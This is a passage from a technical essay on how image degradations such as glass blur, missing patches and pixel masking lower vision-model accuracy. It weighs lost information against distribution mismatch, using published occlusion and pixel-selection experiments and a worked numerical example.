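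Glass blur lowered accuracy more at its weakest setting than at its strongest in all four model families. The Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0 points at the weakest setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strongest. The only parameter listed is the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels. If the random displacement of pixels is the same at every setting, more smoothing would hide the jagged edges that the displacement creates. The smoother picture could then be easier for a model to classify, even though it contains less detail.

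Saxena and colleagues measured how common such reversals are by checking the order of the three losses for every model and graded alteration. A milder setting lowered accuracy more than the next stronger one in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that this can't be sampling variation because the alterations are deterministic. Repeating the test on the same questions would indeed give the same pictures, but a different fifth of the question set could give a different order.

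On MMMU-Pro, the average losses at the three severities were 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 points. With 532 questions, the standard error of a single model's loss is about one point, so many reversals would occur even if the true loss always rose with severity. If severity had no effect, the three losses would be out of order five times in six, or 83% of the time. The observed share of 56.1% is therefore weak evidence either way. The reversals under solarisation and glass blur are more convincing because they are larger and recur across several models.

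### Pictures with most of their patches missing

Alterations that remove much of a picture but lower accuracy only slightly often don't contradict the claim. The claim concerns information about the label, and a large part of a picture may hold very little that isn't also visible elsewhere. For instance, covering the eyes lowered the accuracy of face recognisers far more than covering the lower face, and the eyes may hold more information about who someone is.

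In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet validation photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and set some of the 196 squares to zero. They call the share of squares removed "information loss", though it measures area. With half the squares removed, DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23 million, scored 0.1%, which is chance level. With 90% removed, DeiT-B, a larger transformer, scored 37%.

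Redundancy is the natural explanation for the transformers' results. When small squares scattered over a picture cover half of a dog, the visible half usually still includes some ear, some fur and some leg, and any of these may be enough to identify it. The covered squares then contain little information that the visible ones lack.

The missing information explains little of ResNet-50's loss. DeiT-S was given the same kind of pictures, so at least 69.9 points of that loss were avoidable. Blanking half of a photograph also changed ResNet-50's internal features much more than DeiT-B's. Naseer and colleagues correlated the final features of each whole photograph with those of its half-blanked copy, and found a correlation of 0.13 for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for DeiT-B.

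Self-attention lets a transformer use information from any patch when it processes another, and the deeper layers of DeiT-B concentrated on the patches that were still visible. A convolutional filter combines neighbouring pixels, including those at the edges of black squares. The test may also have favoured the transformers, because the squares coincided with the patches into which DeiT divides a picture, so each patch was either intact or completely blank.

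The loss depends on training as well as design. In *MixPro* (2023), DeiT-S trained on mixtures of pictures did better than the ordinary version at every level of occlusion. So the ordinary DeiT-S, which looked robust next to ResNet-50, lost some accuracy that it could have kept with different training.

Naseer and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. DeiT-S classified them by shape more often than ResNet-50 did, so when missing patches are harmless, the reason isn't necessarily that every patch has the same texture.

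### Classifying from one pixel in twenty

In a more extreme experiment, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, or about 51 pixels from each 32-by-32 picture (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*). A program started from the full picture and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its own answer, until 51 pixels remained and the rest were set to zero. For comparison, the team also kept 51 pixels at random.

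| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full pictures | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Masking 95% of the pixels lowered VGG16's accuracy by either 0.4 or 83.7 points, depending on which pixels remained. The share of pixels removed is therefore almost useless for predicting the loss of accuracy.

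The choice of pixels itself carries information, so the results for selected pixels don't prove that 5% of a picture contains nearly everything a classifier needs. The pixels were selected to support the answer a network gave for the whole picture, so their positions may reveal that answer, much as a grey patch in the shape of a snake reveals a snake. A choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 could encode almost 290 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes 3.3. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the network's predicted class rather than the true one, which keeps the true label out of the selection process. But the prediction is right over 90% of the time, so the positions can still reveal the correct class.

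Random pixels have no such leak, and they give the more trustworthy result. VGG16 reached 53.7% accuracy on random pixels after training on them, over five times chance, while the version trained on full pictures stayed at chance. So at least 43.7 of the 83.7 points lost by the version trained on full pictures were avoidable, and some of the rest may well be due to lost information.

The selected pixels also depended strongly on the network that chose them. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights, scored 25.8% on them. Networks trained from scratch on another network's selections did well, so the evidence was present in the pixel values or their positions, and the second ResNet18 failed because it lacked suitable training.

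Four people who saw only selected pixels from 100 pictures named 19.2% of the objects correctly, compared with about 94% for full CIFAR-10 pictures. This result, together with the networks' results, led Carter and colleagues to suggest that networks may be relying on accidental cues rather than benefiting from redundancy in the pictures. Such cues go with a class in one collection of photographs but have nothing to do with the object. In ImageNet, the pixels that sufficed for a confident answer were often near the border of the picture. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. An Inception v3 network retrained on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for a network of the same design on full photographs.

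Accidental cues, like the background in LAION-C, count as label information as long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. A network that recognises pandas by bamboo therefore loses no accuracy when something covers the panda, which is consistent with the claim. It would lose a lot of accuracy on photographs from a zoo without bamboo, even if they were clear. A small loss under occlusion may therefore come from a network that recognises the object from the parts still visible, or from one that never used the object. Covering the object and the background separately would help to distinguish these cases. Naseer and colleagues did this, using another network to locate the foreground, and found transformers more robust than convolutional networks whether the object or the background was covered.

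Training with missing pixels reduced the reliance on such small sets of pixels. When Carter and colleagues dropped a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing, VGG16's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.7% to 91.1%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with smaller pictures, rose from 74.1% to 80.4%. The network classified more of the degraded pictures correctly although it received fewer pixels of each, which is the opposite of what would happen if the loss followed the amount removed.

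The evidence is inconsistent on whether the number of pixels a network needs shows how much information a picture contains. Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified pictures needed larger sets of pixels than misclassified ones. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found the reverse, and that the size and position of the sets differ between network designs. The sets evidently depend as much on the network as on the picture.

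### What an orderly curve can show

The claim still has considerable support. Within one kind of degradation, accuracy usually falls as severity rises. In VLM-RobustBench, the average loss on MMBench across all 42 graded alterations grew from 0.7 points at low severity to 1.9 at medium and 4.6 at high. The rank correlation between severity and loss averaged 0.71, where 1 would mean that loss always rose with severity. At the extreme of blur, noise or occlusion, nothing recognisable is left in the image, so the whole loss in accuracy comes from the missing information.

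A weaker claim is that more of any one degradation always lowers accuracy further, though a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise may lower it by different amounts. This is roughly true, apart from exceptions such as glass blur. It can also be tested on data such as ImageNet-C, where the severity levels have no common unit across degradations.

The difficulty is that mismatch predicts the same curve. A stronger blur removes more information, but it also makes a picture less like the sharp ones on which the network trained. The worked example with 100 pixels can separate the two effects. In one series, the noise in every pixel grows. In the other, the same 50 pixels are always covered, and only the value that fills them changes:

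| Noise (standard deviation) | Fixed classifier | Value filling 50 pixels | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 0 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% | −0.1 | 87.2% |
| 3 | 74.8% | −0.2 | 74.9% |
| 5 | 65.5% | −0.3 | 62.0% |
| 10 | 57.9% | −0.4 | 53.9% |
| 20 | 54.0% | −1 | 50.0% |

For the noise, the accuracy is Φ(2/σ), where σ is its standard deviation. That is also the best achievable accuracy, so every point lost is information loss. For the covered pixels filled with −v, the accuracy is

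½ · [Φ((10 − 50v)/7.07) + Φ((10 + 50v)/7.07)]

The best achievable accuracy stays at 92.1% throughout that column because the fill contains no information about the class, so the entire decline from 92.1% to 50% is mismatch loss. Both columns fall steadily towards chance, and the accuracies alone don't show which decline reflects missing information.

The end point shows that information loss must eventually become the main cause of errors, but not at what severity. Geirhos and colleagues' fixed network was already at chance level on noisy pictures that a matched network classified well.

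Testing a classifier trained on the same distortion at each severity can partly separate the two kinds of decline. Before fine-tuning, the hardest vertical lines and the hardest mosaics in LAION-C lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss on the lines but less than half of it on the mosaics.
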